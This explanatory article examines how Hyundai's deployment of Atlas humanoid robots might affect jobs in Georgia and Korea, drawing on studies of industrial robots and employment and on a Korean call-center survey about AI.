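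Hyundai could deploy Atlas without layoffs. The Georgia Metaplant is growing, so Hyundai could give the robots some of the work that the expansion creates and still employ more people there than today. In Korea, it could leave jobs unfilled as workers retire. Both approaches would protect current workers better than future ones.

Research on earlier industrial robots gives mixed results. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no effect on total employment, because new service jobs made up for losses in manufacturing. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, many in different jobs, and the manufacturing job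 losses came from companies hiring fewer young people.

The German result fits Hyundai's Korean plants well because they have strong unions and many workers close to retirement. Atlas is therefore more likely to reduce hiring there than to put current union members out of work. This makes the union's demand for 500 new jobs more sensible than the small number suggests, although the union would need similar promises every few years to maintain its membership.

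A study of Spanish manufacturers by Michael Koch and colleagues (2021) found that companies that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10% on average, while those that didn't lost jobs as their competitors grew. This is close to the union's fear about Georgia, because the Metaplant could use robots and hire more people while one of the group's older plants in Korea loses production to it.

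These studies mainly covered robot arms that did a narrow range of tasks. If Atlas eventually learns both sorting and assembly, it could affect many more jobs than those machines did. The effect will be smaller if it remains slow and needs a lot of help.

Robots can also change the work that people keep. *When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?* (Lee, 2026) describes a rough comparison, a survey of Korean call centers by the Federation of Korean Trade Unions. After AI began answering simple questions, each worker handled 13.9% fewer calls, but the average call grew from 6.95 to 7.55 minutes because the harder ones were left. Total time on calls fell by only about 6%. In a car plant, people might similarly be left with the tangled parts and damaged containers that Atlas can't handle. They would benefit from lifting less, but the work might not be easier.

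Only 1.5% of the call center workers said their employer had consulted labor about introducing the AI. Hyundai's Korean union did much better, even without a veto. If the company keeps its promise, union members will at least hear about a new robot before it arrives.
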